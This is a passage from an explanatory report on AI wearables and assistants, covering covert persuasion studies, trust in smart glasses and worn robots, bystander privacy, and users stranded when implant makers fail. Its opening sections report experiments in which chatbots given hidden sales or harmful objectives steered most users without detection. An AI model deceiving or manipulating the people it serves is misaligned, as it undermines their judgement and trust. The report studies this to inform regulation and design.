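| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

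Replacing a search engine with a chatbot made little difference on its own to sales of sponsored books, but sales rose sharply when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. Only 22% of the people who spoke to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Adding labels and a warning lowered its success by about six points, which could be due to chance. Hiding its intent to persuade reduced sales by more, though it still sold far more sponsored books than the neutral chatbot.

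This is good evidence that a third party can steer purchases through an assistant without most users noticing. It doesn't show that users ended up with worse books, because the sponsored books were chosen at random.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an assistant could steer people towards harmful choices. Their 233 participants rated options in imaginary situations, talked to an assistant and rated the options again. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases when the assistant had a hidden objective, compared with 13% when it was neutral. The gap was also large for purchases, although the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% while the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. Giving the assistant established psychological tactics did not make it more effective overall. Participants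 had nothing to lose, however, and might have been more careful with their own money.

### A pulse that is not the wearer's

A wristband can influence its wearer without words. EmotionCheck, which Jean Costa and his colleagues at Cornell University first presented in 2016, taps the wrist with a rhythm like a pulse but slower than the wearer's real one. Costa told The Cornell Daily Sun, in *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), that wearers who aren't thinking about the vibrations have the impression that they are feeling their own pulse. *EmotionCheck* (Costa, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 67 people in which the false slow heartbeat helped keep anxiety down.

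A later smartwatch version, from 2019, tested both slow and fast vibrations. Costa reports in *Boostmeup* that 72 people took maths tests under pressure. Those who felt a slow rhythm became less anxious and scored better, while a fast rhythm had the opposite effects. This difference suggests that the speed of the vibration mattered as well as its presence.

Such effects may depend on what wearers believe about the device. In a study of the commercial wristband doppel, reported by PsyPost, researchers told two groups of 25 people that the band would monitor their blood pressure while they prepared a speech. In fact, the band gave one group a slow, heartbeat-like vibration and was switched off for the other. Anxiety rose less in the first group. Since the other group felt no vibration, any gentle vibration might have worked as well.

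Two other studies give reason for caution. *Wearables in ADHD* summarises an eight-week trial of doppel with 49 young adults, in which vibrations linked to heart rate did no better than fixed patterns. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) let 30 people feel their true heartbeat while they watched frightening film clips. The clips seemed to disturb them less, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Kim and colleagues say Costa's two devices relied on inputs that were deceptive or not in real time.

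False signals can affect other feelings too. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, hearing a faster heartbeat made people expect more pain, and this changed how painful identical electric shocks felt. *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception* reports that people felt less anxious during a quarrel with a partner when they heard their own voice altered to sound calmer.

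None of these experiments measured whether a false signal made anyone buy something or agree to a request. A rhythm that calms a student before an exam might also calm a shopper who has good reason to hesitate, but that is a guess.

### Advice through glasses and earphones

Researchers have begun to test AI assistants in glasses and earphones, but no published experiment appears to have given one a hidden commercial aim. Existing studies mostly examine whether the help is useful and how it feels. *The Pen* (2026) studied an assistant that people put on their ear for a single episode of help. Participants felt more in control when they started it deliberately. They were often unsure when an episode had begun, but taking the device off felt like a definite end.

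Laboratory systems partly support the first premise. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes one called AiGet, which uses the wearer's gaze, surroundings and personal profile to decide which facts to offer. AiGet is designed to inform, but a sponsor's assistant could use the same inputs to time an advertisement.

It is not yet known whether wearers would notice being steered. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) calls for research on whether people can notice, correct and recover from mistaken help while they carry on with what they are doing. It also warns designers not to treat an accepted suggestion as evidence that the suggestion helped. An assistant trained to get its suggestions accepted could learn to steer wearers even without a sponsor, for the same reason that a walking app rewarded for immediate steps can learn to send too many prompts.

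### Bee's mistake about moving house

The Bee wristband wrongly claimed that moving house was making Eadicicco anxious. The software may have misread one remark, which is a simpler explanation than an attempt to manipulate her feelings. Nothing in her account suggests that Amazon stood to gain from the advice that followed.

Manipulation requires an aim that isn't the wearer's and a method that bypasses her judgement. If Bee had used the supposed anxiety to recommend removal insurance and hidden that an insurer was paying for the recommendation, that would have been manipulation even if the wearer really had been anxious. Real anxiety would probably have made the manipulation more effective.

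Letting users mark an insight as inaccurate, as Amazon does, is a sensible remedy when the assistant guesses wrong about them. But if the assistant is serving someone else's aim, the same corrections give it a more accurate picture of the person it is being used to influence.

A wrong guess can still do harm. The heartbeat studies suggest that people can accept a false signal about their own body as real. A wearer who hears "you seem anxious" in her ear before a difficult meeting might become anxious, although no study here has tested a spoken remark like this. Eadicicco had the advantage of reading Bee's message later, on a screen, when she could disagree with it.

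### Do wearers resist, and do brands pay?

One recent experiment suggests that people can be hard to persuade, even by an adviser they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave away an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a similar finding, in which an AI's conversational personality changed how trustworthy it seemed but didn't reliably change people's decisions.

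Nobody had instructed Maier's chatbot to argue for a particular amount, and it mostly agreed with people, affirming what they planned to do in 87% of conversations. When the researchers asked the same model the donation question directly, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37. The AI in Hackenburg's donation experiment was instructed to raise money and did so. The sums involved also differed between the two experiments, so the instructions may not explain the whole contrast. Still, results from a chatbot that mostly agrees with people don't show that they could resist one with a sales target.

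A second reply is that companies will avoid manipulating customers because customers punish brands they catch doing it. Salvi and colleagues tested a small version of this. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group, the share fell by about one point.

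So the penalty was modest. Similarly, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) found that steering worked just as well on people who noticed it. However, a free book is a poor measure of lost loyalty, and a company that sells glasses risks a larger scandal than any single advertiser. The bigger problem for this reply is that somebody has to catch the company first, and journalists and competitors, who can see a billboard, cannot hear a sentence whispered to one person.

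The third reply is that the same channel can improve people's thinking. *Wearable Reasoner* (2020), by Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was an early demonstration. Their device listens to a spoken argument and tells the wearer whether the speaker has supported it with evidence. In a small study, when the device also explained its verdict, participants found supported claims more reasonable than unsupported ones and agreed more with the supported claims.

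That benefit is a reason not to ban private advice altogether. It doesn't answer Rosenberg, who accepts that such devices can help but worries about who sets their aims. Danry's device also checks whether a speaker offers evidence, not whether the evidence is true, so a salesperson could pass with an invented statistic. Since people in Hackenburg's experiments were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a wearer might trust the statistic more once the device had passed it.

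### Would a whispered advertisement break EU law?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
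- Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that the company need not intend the harm and that harm can build up over time. They also say that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not count as manipulative in themselves.

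Suppose an assistant tells its wearer that the café on the corner makes the coffee they like, but hides that the café paid for the recommendation. Concealing the payment is arguably deceptive. A regulator could try to prove the effect on decisions with an experiment like Salvi's, in which the share of people who chose a sponsored book was about 34 percentage points higher when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when it stayed neutral. Such an experiment establishes an effect on a group, but it can't identify which individuals would have chosen differently.

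The case would almost certainly fail on the harm condition. Buying a €4 coffee is not significant harm, and even one extra coffee a week comes to only about €200 a year. The outcome could change if the assistant inferred that its wearer was in debt and whispered an offer of a high-interest loan from a lender it did not name. The likely harm would then be much greater. A separate ban in Article 5, on AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, might also apply. It too requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

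The café would probably still be breaking older consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading if this is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have bought. It does not require the harm to be significant. But a company could comply by announcing the sponsor, and Salvi's labels did little to weaken the chatbot's influence.

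In a separate essay, Rosenberg (2026) goes further and proposes prohibiting the loop itself, whether or not it causes harm. Conversational AI would not be allowed to use feedback to talk people into anything they hadn't explicitly asked for help with. Even then, it could do so only for medical, health and educational uses that people opt into. The rule would cover the coffee example as well as the loan. To enforce it, a regulator would have to examine what the assistant was optimising, because the remark about the café would sound the same whether or not anyone had paid for it.

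## How far should wearers and the people around them trust these devices?

A wearer whose assistant recommends the café on the corner for its coffee can't inspect what the assistant is optimising for, and neither can a regulator. She has to judge how far to rely on it mostly by whether its past advice turned out well.

In "Trust in Automation" (2004), the standard account of this problem, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little ignore or abandon it when it would have helped. Calibrated trust avoids both errors by matching reliance to how well the system serves the user in a given situation. For example, someone might rely on smart glasses to read a street sign in daylight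 but not a medicine label in dim light.

### Competence, loyalty and data

The wearer of a pair of AI glasses may be trusting three different things:

- The glasses are competent, so their answers are usually right.
- They work for her, and not for a sponsor or for the maker's sales figures.
- The maker handles her recordings as it promised.

Competence, freedom from bias and privacy each need separate evidence. A wearer can test her glasses' competence by following their walking directions and checking whether they get her there. But even if they are right 99 times out of 100, she still doesn't know whether they chose a route because it passes a sponsor's shop. The persuasive chatbot that sold Kindle books was good at selling them, and most of its users noticed no bias. Testing for bias would require comparing its recommendations with and without the sponsor. Neither test would reveal who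 can watch the wearer's recordings on the maker's servers, which would take an audit or a court case. A maker can also keep all its privacy promises and still sell glasses that misread signs.

Wearers get evidence about competence every day but hardly any about the other two, so a run of good directions could easily raise their trust in all three.

### When guidance in a headset is wrong

Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested how people respond to wrong advice in a headset that overlays graphics on the wearer's view (*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, 2025). The 32 participants had 20 seconds per trial to decide which of four imaginary coffee machines in a real two-floor building would get them a cup soonest. They had to allow one second per metre of walking and 15 seconds for each person in the queue.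 A machine 40 metres away with three people waiting would take 85 seconds, while one 70 metres away with no queue would take 70.

In half the trials, an AI suggested a machine. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best machine, two were a middling one and one was the worst. The best choice scored one point and a middling one half a point, so anyone who followed every suggestion would average 0.75 points. Participants saw the machines either on a small floor plan or in an "X-ray" view, which showed them through the walls in their actual positions.

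| | Floor plan | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Bad suggestions accepted, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 5 | 0.84 | 1.63 |

X-ray users accepted almost half of the bad suggestions, compared with about a quarter for floor-plan users. Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to help, because its users didn't have to match a map to the building. They conclude that the main problem was over-reliance, since X-ray users accepted bad suggestions more often than people choosing at random would have. But X-ray users also rejected good suggestions about twice as often as floor-plan users did, which suggests the X-ray view mainly made the advice harder to check. In interviews, participants said that machines behind a wall looked closer than the actual walking distance, and that the figures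 in a queue hid one another. Some also said the realistic display made them trust the AI more.

The right amount of reliance differed between the two views even though the AI was the same. With the floor plan, people were more accurate on their own than the AI was, so they could ignore it without doing worse. With the X-ray view, they would have done slightly better by following it every time. Participants were about equally confident in both views, so the X-ray users did not seem to realise how much worse their choices were. They also never learned whether a choice had been right, whereas someone who walks to a real coffee machine finds out.

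Liu and colleagues left out the AI's uncertainty to isolate the effect of the view, so nobody knows whether showing it would have helped. In principle, it could help a lot. If the AI had marked exactly its three bad suggestions as doubtful, X-ray users who followed the other five and scored their unaided 0.66 on the doubtful ones would have averaged about 0.87. Marking suggestions as doubtful at random would not help, and a wearer in a hurry might ignore even accurate warnings. Explanations are another popular remedy, but Liu and colleagues review several earlier studies which found that explanations increased over-reliance. Advice through an earpiece may be harder still to check, since a spoken "turn left" gives the wearer nothing to compare with the scene.

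All the participants in *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of a phone app that highlights obstacles for people with low vision, noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlighting with what they could see themselves. One thought the app was more accurate after she switched from solid overlays, which covered the objects, to outlines. Five developed theories about why the errors happened and changed how they used the app, for instance by holding the phone upright. Two found no pattern, including one for whom the app had marked a drink bottle as a pole and missed a bench nearby. These reports can't show how many errors went unnoticed, and users can lower a phone, unlike a display in front of their eyes.

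### How quickly trust returns

Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025), in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, studied what happens to trust when a worn robot fails and then works again. Nine people wore a motorised gripper on the forearm and used it to move foam blocks. They believed it responded to their voices, but a researcher was operating it. The gripper worked for the first 27 grasps. During the next 27, it stopped before closing fully in four of every nine grasps, and participants had to complete the grasp by bending the wrist back. It then worked for the final 27.

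Average trust in the gripper, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100%, rose from 69% before people wore it to 86% after they first used it. Trust fell significantly while the gripper was making errors, even though participants dropped no more blocks than before and took no longer. Chang and colleagues take this to suggest that performance and trust can diverge. The drop also looks like good calibration, because the gripper had become less competent and the wearers were compensating.

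Over the last 27 grasps, trust returned to about its original level, but it is less clear whether it should have. After 27 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Chang and colleagues cite estimates that people make 4,000 to 7,000 grasps a day, so even a 1% failure rate would mean 40 to 70 failed grasps daily. Participants had also seen the error and its remedy demonstrated beforehand, and the worst a failure could do was drop a foam block. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how trust recovers after a spilled cup of hot coffee, or about trust over months of use. The review *Exoskeleton robotics* calls trust between people and these robots a critical but understudied variable.

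Whether trust recovers also depends on the task. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that touched people while bathing or feeding them, though the robots were not worn. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust dropped when the robot began making mistakes, then returned to its starting level while the mistakes continued. In the feeding task, it stayed low. People may have learned that the bathing errors were harmless, which would be calibration, or they may just have got used to them.

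Wearers can't adjust their trust to faults they don't notice. In *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton*, researchers deliberately weakened the support from a powered knee brace. Wearers rated the brace as less supportive when the fault was medium or large, but a small fault did not significantly change their ratings. Wearers might therefore trust a brace for too long if it lost strength gradually.

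Lasting distrust also causes problems. *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback* reports that people with artificial hands worried about holding babies and shaking hands. They had to watch the artificial hand because they couldn't be sure what it was doing, and many said they would choose reliability over extra functions.

Some people keep using a system they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student whose chatbot gave him a false investment figure said it couldn't break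 his trust because he had never trusted it.

Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot, and the study recruited people who still used chatbots every day, so it excluded anyone who had given up after an error. The business owner could also make the presentation herself, but an exoskeleton's wearer can't always make up for a failure halfway down a flight of stairs.

### Distrust makes muscles tense

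Mueller and colleagues warn that distrustful users may tense up against a device that moves them. Tensing the opposing muscles around a joint stiffens it, and a motor or stimulator must overcome that stiffness to move the limb. The device then works less well than it does for relaxed users, which gives nervous users a reason to keep distrusting it. Some nervous users may also trigger an automatic stop, such as the one in the generative muscle stimulation system, which can't distinguish fear from a decision to resist.

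Mueller and colleagues give no measurements for this effect, and the gripper study tests it only indirectly. Participants applied more force when the gripper failed, but they needed some of that force to finish the grasp, and most measures of muscle activity did not change significantly. After the errors had stopped and reported trust had recovered, participants still built up force faster at the start of each lift than they had before the errors (p = 0.048). This was the only hint of lingering wariness, and practice could also explain it.

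Users are probably easier to reassure if they can tell what the device is doing. An exoskeleton wearer quoted in *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* had to look to find out whether the suit was still pushing. In their review *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, Natividad and Yeow (2026) argue that trust depends on whether the robot stays out of the way when inactive, whether it helps at predictable moments, and whether the wearer can understand why the help has changed. They add that unexplained changes can make people less willing to use a robot even when its performance improves. However, users' feeling of control can mislead them, so a user being relaxed doesn't prove that the device is trustworthy.

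### What people wrote about a camera that remembers

Laboratory studies like these mostly concern competence. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analysed online comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025, to find out how the public sees the makers and owners of such devices. The camera saves short clips when it detects a change in its wearer's surroundings or activity, and generative AI turns them into daily summaries and an archive the wearer can search.

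The researchers collected 5,053 comments from August to December 2025, 2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese, from TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They left out posts from the company's own accounts. Software grouped the comments by topic, separately for each language. The first author then read and labelled a sample from each group, and two colleagues reviewed the labels.

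Commenters in both English and Chinese compared the camera to *Black Mirror* and *1984*, worried about people being filmed without consent, or said that privacy was already lost. Others thought it could help people with dementia or ADHD, or asked about the price and the battery. English comments more often mentioned hacking and distrust of large technology companies. Chinese comments more often described the camera as a tool for employers to control workers or for governments to monitor citizens, and many described its spread as inevitable.

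Recordings may not settle disputes, although some English-speaking commenters hoped they would. One called the camera "bad news for gaslighters", meaning people who make others doubt their own memories. The hope is understandable, especially for someone whose partner keeps denying what he said. But the camera saves only selected clips, so it might keep the shouting and miss the remark that started it. An AI summary could also attribute a feeling or motive to someone who didn't have it, as Bee did with Eadicicco. And the owner decides which clips to look up and show, so the recording may give the wearer more power than the other person.

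Comments can't show how people would behave. Someone who jokes about *Black Mirror* may buy the camera anyway, and many of the commenters had probably only seen an influencer's review. Commenters also aren't a representative sample of the public, and Ma and colleagues don't report how common each theme was. They attribute the contrast between the languages partly to culture, but the two groups wrote on different platforms and under different posts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that findings about a single product may not apply to others.

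### The dispute over camera glasses

A bystander, someone sensed or recorded by a device that another person wears, gains little from the recording and can't consent to it in advance if the meeting is unplanned. A wearer can learn from months of use how far to trust a device, but a bystander may be near it for only ten minutes. The main questions for bystanders are how the wearer will behave and what the maker will do with the data.

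Dhananjay Yadav, whose company NeoSapien sells a pendant that transcribes speech, accepts that a customer who agrees to an app's terms can't agree on behalf of everyone they later meet. He told Shivam (2026), in *AI wearables can listen and watch*, that people should also consent to each purpose separately. A colleague might agree to a transcript of a meeting but not to an analysis of her emotions or the use of her words to train an AI model.

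Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have drawn the strongest objections. *From smart glasses to AI pins*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in September 2026, describes a lawsuit accusing Meta and Luxottica of America of making misleading privacy claims. According to the suit, footage from the glasses went to Meta's servers to train AI, and workers viewed and labelled recordings of people undressing, using bathrooms and handling financial information. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, said the people in the recordings often seemed unaware of the camera.

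Meta says it will contest these allegations. In its response, it does not deny reviewing user data, but says that companies across the industry do so to improve their products and that it filters out identifying information. Removing someone's name would be little comfort if a stranger had watched them undressing. The suit is about the third kind of trust, whether the maker handles data as promised. The plaintiffs are consumers, to whom Meta made its promises, so a bystander who received no promise would need a different legal claim.

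Several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted the use of the glasses. These rules spare customers from confronting wearers themselves, but staff have to recognise the glasses, and a strict rule could exclude people who depend on them to read a menu.

Some makers are leaving the camera out of their smart glasses. Even Realities sells a pair without one, and Meta was preparing its own, according to reports in September. Meta's would keep their microphones, which can capture private conversations. Jitesh Ubrani of the research firm IDC points out that phones with cameras caused similar unease at first. People may get used to glasses with cameras too, although someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up.

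### Why a recording light is weak notice

Meta relies mainly on a light to show bystanders when its glasses are filming. Ireland's Data Protection Commission questioned whether the light gave people enough notice, and Meta made it larger and added a blinking pattern. After some users found ways to block it, Meta made the camera switch off when anything covers the light.

These changes make the light harder to defeat, but a bystander still has to face the wearer, notice the light and know what it means. Even then, they can't tell from the light whether the glasses are sending the footage to a server, who might watch it or how long the company will keep it. Deleting the original may not help either, since Shivam notes that a transcript or summary can preserve someone's words after the audio is gone.

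A signal can also come too late. Apple's Live Rewind, a feature of its latest watch, shows the wearer what people said in the previous 15 seconds. Apple says that the feature works only when the wearer presses a button twice, that the speech is processed on the watch, and that the watch plays a chime. These are real safeguards, but the chime plays after people have spoken, so it can't help them decide whether to say the words it captures.

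Even a bystander who sees the light in time may have no good way to object. On a train or at work, leaving may be impractical, and asking a stranger to take off their glasses could start an argument, particularly if the lenses are prescription.

### The same dinner in New York and California

In New York, a guest at a dinner party can generally use a wristband to record the conversation legally without telling anyone. The state's eavesdropping law covers people who record a conversation when they are not present and no participant has consented, but the guest is present and consents.

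In California, the guest would need everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A conversation is confidential if a participant could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording it, which is likely in a private home and less so in a crowded bar. Recording one without everyone's consent is a crime, and the other guests could sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

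New York's eavesdropping law doesn't require a recording light, but a light could matter under California's. A guest who saw it, understood it and kept talking would find it harder to claim that she had expected privacy than one who never noticed it. Both laws protect conversations, so they would offer little protection to someone the wearer filmed without sound from across the street.

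## Can the user switch the device off, have it removed or keep it working?

Someone wearing a recording wristband at dinner can put it in her bag if her friends object to it. A woman whose brain implant reduces the tremor in her hands can usually switch it off, but the tremor then returns, and only a surgeon can remove the implant. If she wants to keep it, she may have trouble keeping it working after the company that maintains it closes.

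### What stopping means for five devices

| Device | Who can stop it | How fast | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | The wearer | Seconds | The assistant, and clear sight if the lenses are prescription |
| Muscle stimulator | The wearer, by voice, by resisting or by peeling off the electrodes | Up to a few seconds | Help with the movement |
| Speech implant | The user, on screen, or a carer | Seconds | Fluent conversation |
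| Deep brain stimulator | The patient, with a handset, or a clinician | The current stops at once | Relief from symptoms, over minutes to hours |
| Defibrillator | A clinician with a programmer, or in most models anyone with a magnet | At once with a magnet, otherwise when a clinician is available | Protection from a dangerous heart rhythm |

A user may not feel the full effect of switching a device off right away. In a 2003 study, Temperli and colleagues switched off deep brain stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease. Tremor returned within minutes, slowness and stiffness worsened over the next half hour to an hour, and problems with posture and walking took three or four hours to return. A patient who tried ten minutes without stimulation would underestimate how much it helps her. Someone whose defibrillator no longer gives shocks may notice no difference until they develop a dangerous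 heart rhythm that requires one.

Removing an implant is a bigger step than switching it off. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing implants from the brain or spinal cord. Infection was the most common reason for removal, appearing in 67 of them. A few people with Parkinson's disease had such severe withdrawal after losing their deep brain stimulation (DBS) that they nearly died in intensive care. Two others had a crisis because they could not afford an emergency replacement. The average cost of removing a DBS system was $12,729 in one study in the review.

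### Why an off switch may give little freedom

An off switch lets users stop device behaviour they dislike. It also gives the maker a reason to avoid such behaviour, because dissatisfied users can stop using the device. Both protections are weaker for users who can't move or speak without it.

Ian Burkhart was paralysed from the shoulders down at 19. In a trial called NeuroLife, an implant read his intended hand movements from his brain and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles. He learned to play guitar solos in a video game. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that funding ran out after seven and a half years. Without the system, he could no longer move his hand in that way.

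Casey Harrell, who talks through a speech implant, faced a similar prospect before his operation. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he says that without his voice he would have lost his livelihood and "would just be cut out" of society.

Suppose a company replaces the language model in an implant like Harrell's with one that changes more of the user's words. Even if the new model slowed him down by a quarter and got one word in ten wrong, he would probably keep using it, because typing with a head-controlled mouse was far slower. The company would therefore learn very little from his continued use about whether he liked the change. It could also raise its price a lot before he stopped using the implant.

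The danger in depending on a device comes from relying on one supplier, which can change the device, charge more for it or go out of business. Dependence is not a harm in itself, since Burkhart's device gave him years of hand movement that he would otherwise not have had.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

The company Second Sight made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 points. Electrodes in the eye stimulated the retina in that pattern. Terry Byland, who had a Second Sight implant in each eye, could see people's arms move and follow the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing. He describes this in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), made with the reporters who investigated the company for IEEE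 Spectrum.

The company that made the Argus II implant told patients to expect upgrades that would sharpen their sight. In July 2019 it wrote to say that it would stop making the device, but that the level of support would not change and it had secured future supplies. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment, without telling the people who had its implants.

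Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, had just learned that he was eligible for an upgrade when he heard rumours and rang his rehabilitation therapist, who said, "We all just got laid off." He did not get the upgrade. Byland had spent five days testing new software in 2018 and expected a call afterwards. None came, so he eventually rang the company himself. He still thinks its engineers did their best and that everything else failed when the money ran out.

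Byland's implants were still working in 2022, but nobody could repair them if they broke. Doerr's implant also worked, but his dentist was afraid to X-ray him, and when a doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether an MRI scan was safe. Second Sight had some spare glasses and processing units, but it wrote to users about them only after the reporters began asking questions. One user tried to crowdsource a replacement unit, according to Fierce Biotech.

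Another patient, Barbara Campbell, lost her artificial sight in 2013 when her implant failed while she was changing trains in New York. This happened years before the company withdrew support, so her case shows that the hardware could break but doesn't show the effects of abandonment. Not everyone lost their artificial sight as soon as support ended. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* (2025) surveyed ten users, most of them in 2023 and 2024, who had used the implant for between about four and ten years.

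The company's promise depended on sales, which fell far short of its target. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, report that the company aimed to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval, but only about 350 had received the implant after nearly a decade. Sales brought in about $32 million, compared with almost $300 million from investment and grants. Surgery and rehabilitation added about $350,000 to the cost of each device.

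Second Sight's successor, Cortigent, is developing a brain implant for blindness called Orion. Five people had the implant in 2022. In August 2026, Cortigent's parent company announced a merger with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that had ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) notes that auditors doubted whether Cortigent could stay in business, and that ClearOne disclosed the same doubt about itself in its annual report. The companies hope to raise $10 million to $15 million, and Cortigent has described a trial with about 60 more patients.

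### A seizure warning that Rita Leggett wanted to keep

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had lived with epilepsy since birth. During one seizure she fell down a flight of stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. In November 2010, aged 49, she joined the first human trial of a device from the Seattle company NeuroVista. A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on her brain and connected it to a transmitter in her chest. An algorithm fitted to recordings of her brain activity monitored it for signs of a coming seizure.

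The researchers had told Leggett to expect about 15 minutes' warning of a seizure from a red light on a unit she carried. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes the first alert, which came while she was at the hairdresser and gave her time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, and the seizures stopped. The device was this effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

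One participant told Gilbert and colleagues that "with this device I found myself". Leggett told Kenneally much the same.

In 2013 a neurologist told a woman with a NeuroVista implant that the company had run out of money and the device had to come out, because the company would not be there to help if the battery died, a wire broke or the site became infected. Vooijs and colleagues report that she and her husband considered a second mortgage to keep the implant. She finally consented to its removal and described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. Nobody offered her counselling. When the philosopher Frederic Gilbert rang two years later, she said no one else had asked how she felt. When Kenneally visited her in 2020, she wept and said she missed the device.

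Accounts differ on how much choice Leggett had. In a 2023 paper quoted by the Star-Telegram, Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argue that the company "dismissed the objections and resistance" she raised. Leggett told Kenneally that everyone had been sympathetic and had let her keep the implant as long as possible. Both accounts can be true, because people may be sympathetic and still leave a patient with only one realistic option.

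Gilbert, Ienca and Cook conclude that a person who agrees to an implant has not thereby agreed to its removal. They also suggest that Leggett and the device had together become a new person, with rights of her own. *Consent in flux* (2026) argues more modestly that losing a device means more to a user when it has become part of how she acts than when she experiences it as a tool, which she could replace like a broken keyboard.

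The case for requiring separate consent doesn't depend on the idea of a new person, since surgeons already need consent for any operation on a competent adult. Requiring it would also have helped Leggett less than it seems, because by refusing surgery she would have kept the electrodes but not the engineers or spare parts that made the warnings possible. She also needed somebody with a duty to maintain the device and the money to do it.

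Hannah Galvin, another participant, wanted her device removed. It correctly detected up to a hundred tiny seizures a day and flashed at her constantly. She became depressed, felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her complaints seriously, and was relieved when the device was removed. A rule that only stopped companies from removing implants would not have helped her.

### Ten days' notice for the AI Pin

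In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg compares Second Sight's failure to the "bricking" of consumer gadgets that stop working when their makers end support. One such gadget was Humane's AI Pin, a clip-on voice assistant.

Humane sold the pin for about $700 at first and required a subscription of $24 a month. Its limited warranty covered hardware defects for one year. The warranty excluded software and loss of access if Humane ended a customer's account or subscription, so it did not protect the service that made the pin useful.

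On 18 February 2025 Humane announced that its servers would shut down on 28 February. Its notice, quoted by Gruber (2025), said that offline features "like battery level" would still work. HP was paying $116 million for Humane's software, patents and the services of its staff, but Nolan (2025), in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*, explains that the pin would be discontinued. Engadget reported that customers had ten days to download their data before Humane deleted it. Refunds went only to people whose pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024, so most buyers got nothing back, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025). Someone who bought a pin in April 2024 and paid for ten months of service would have spent about $940.

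The owners lost money, data and perhaps a habit, but they could go back to their phones. Leggett's seizures became unpredictable again. The two companies failed in much the same way, which is a good reason to base rules on what users could lose as well as on the kind of company.

### Changing an implant without surgery

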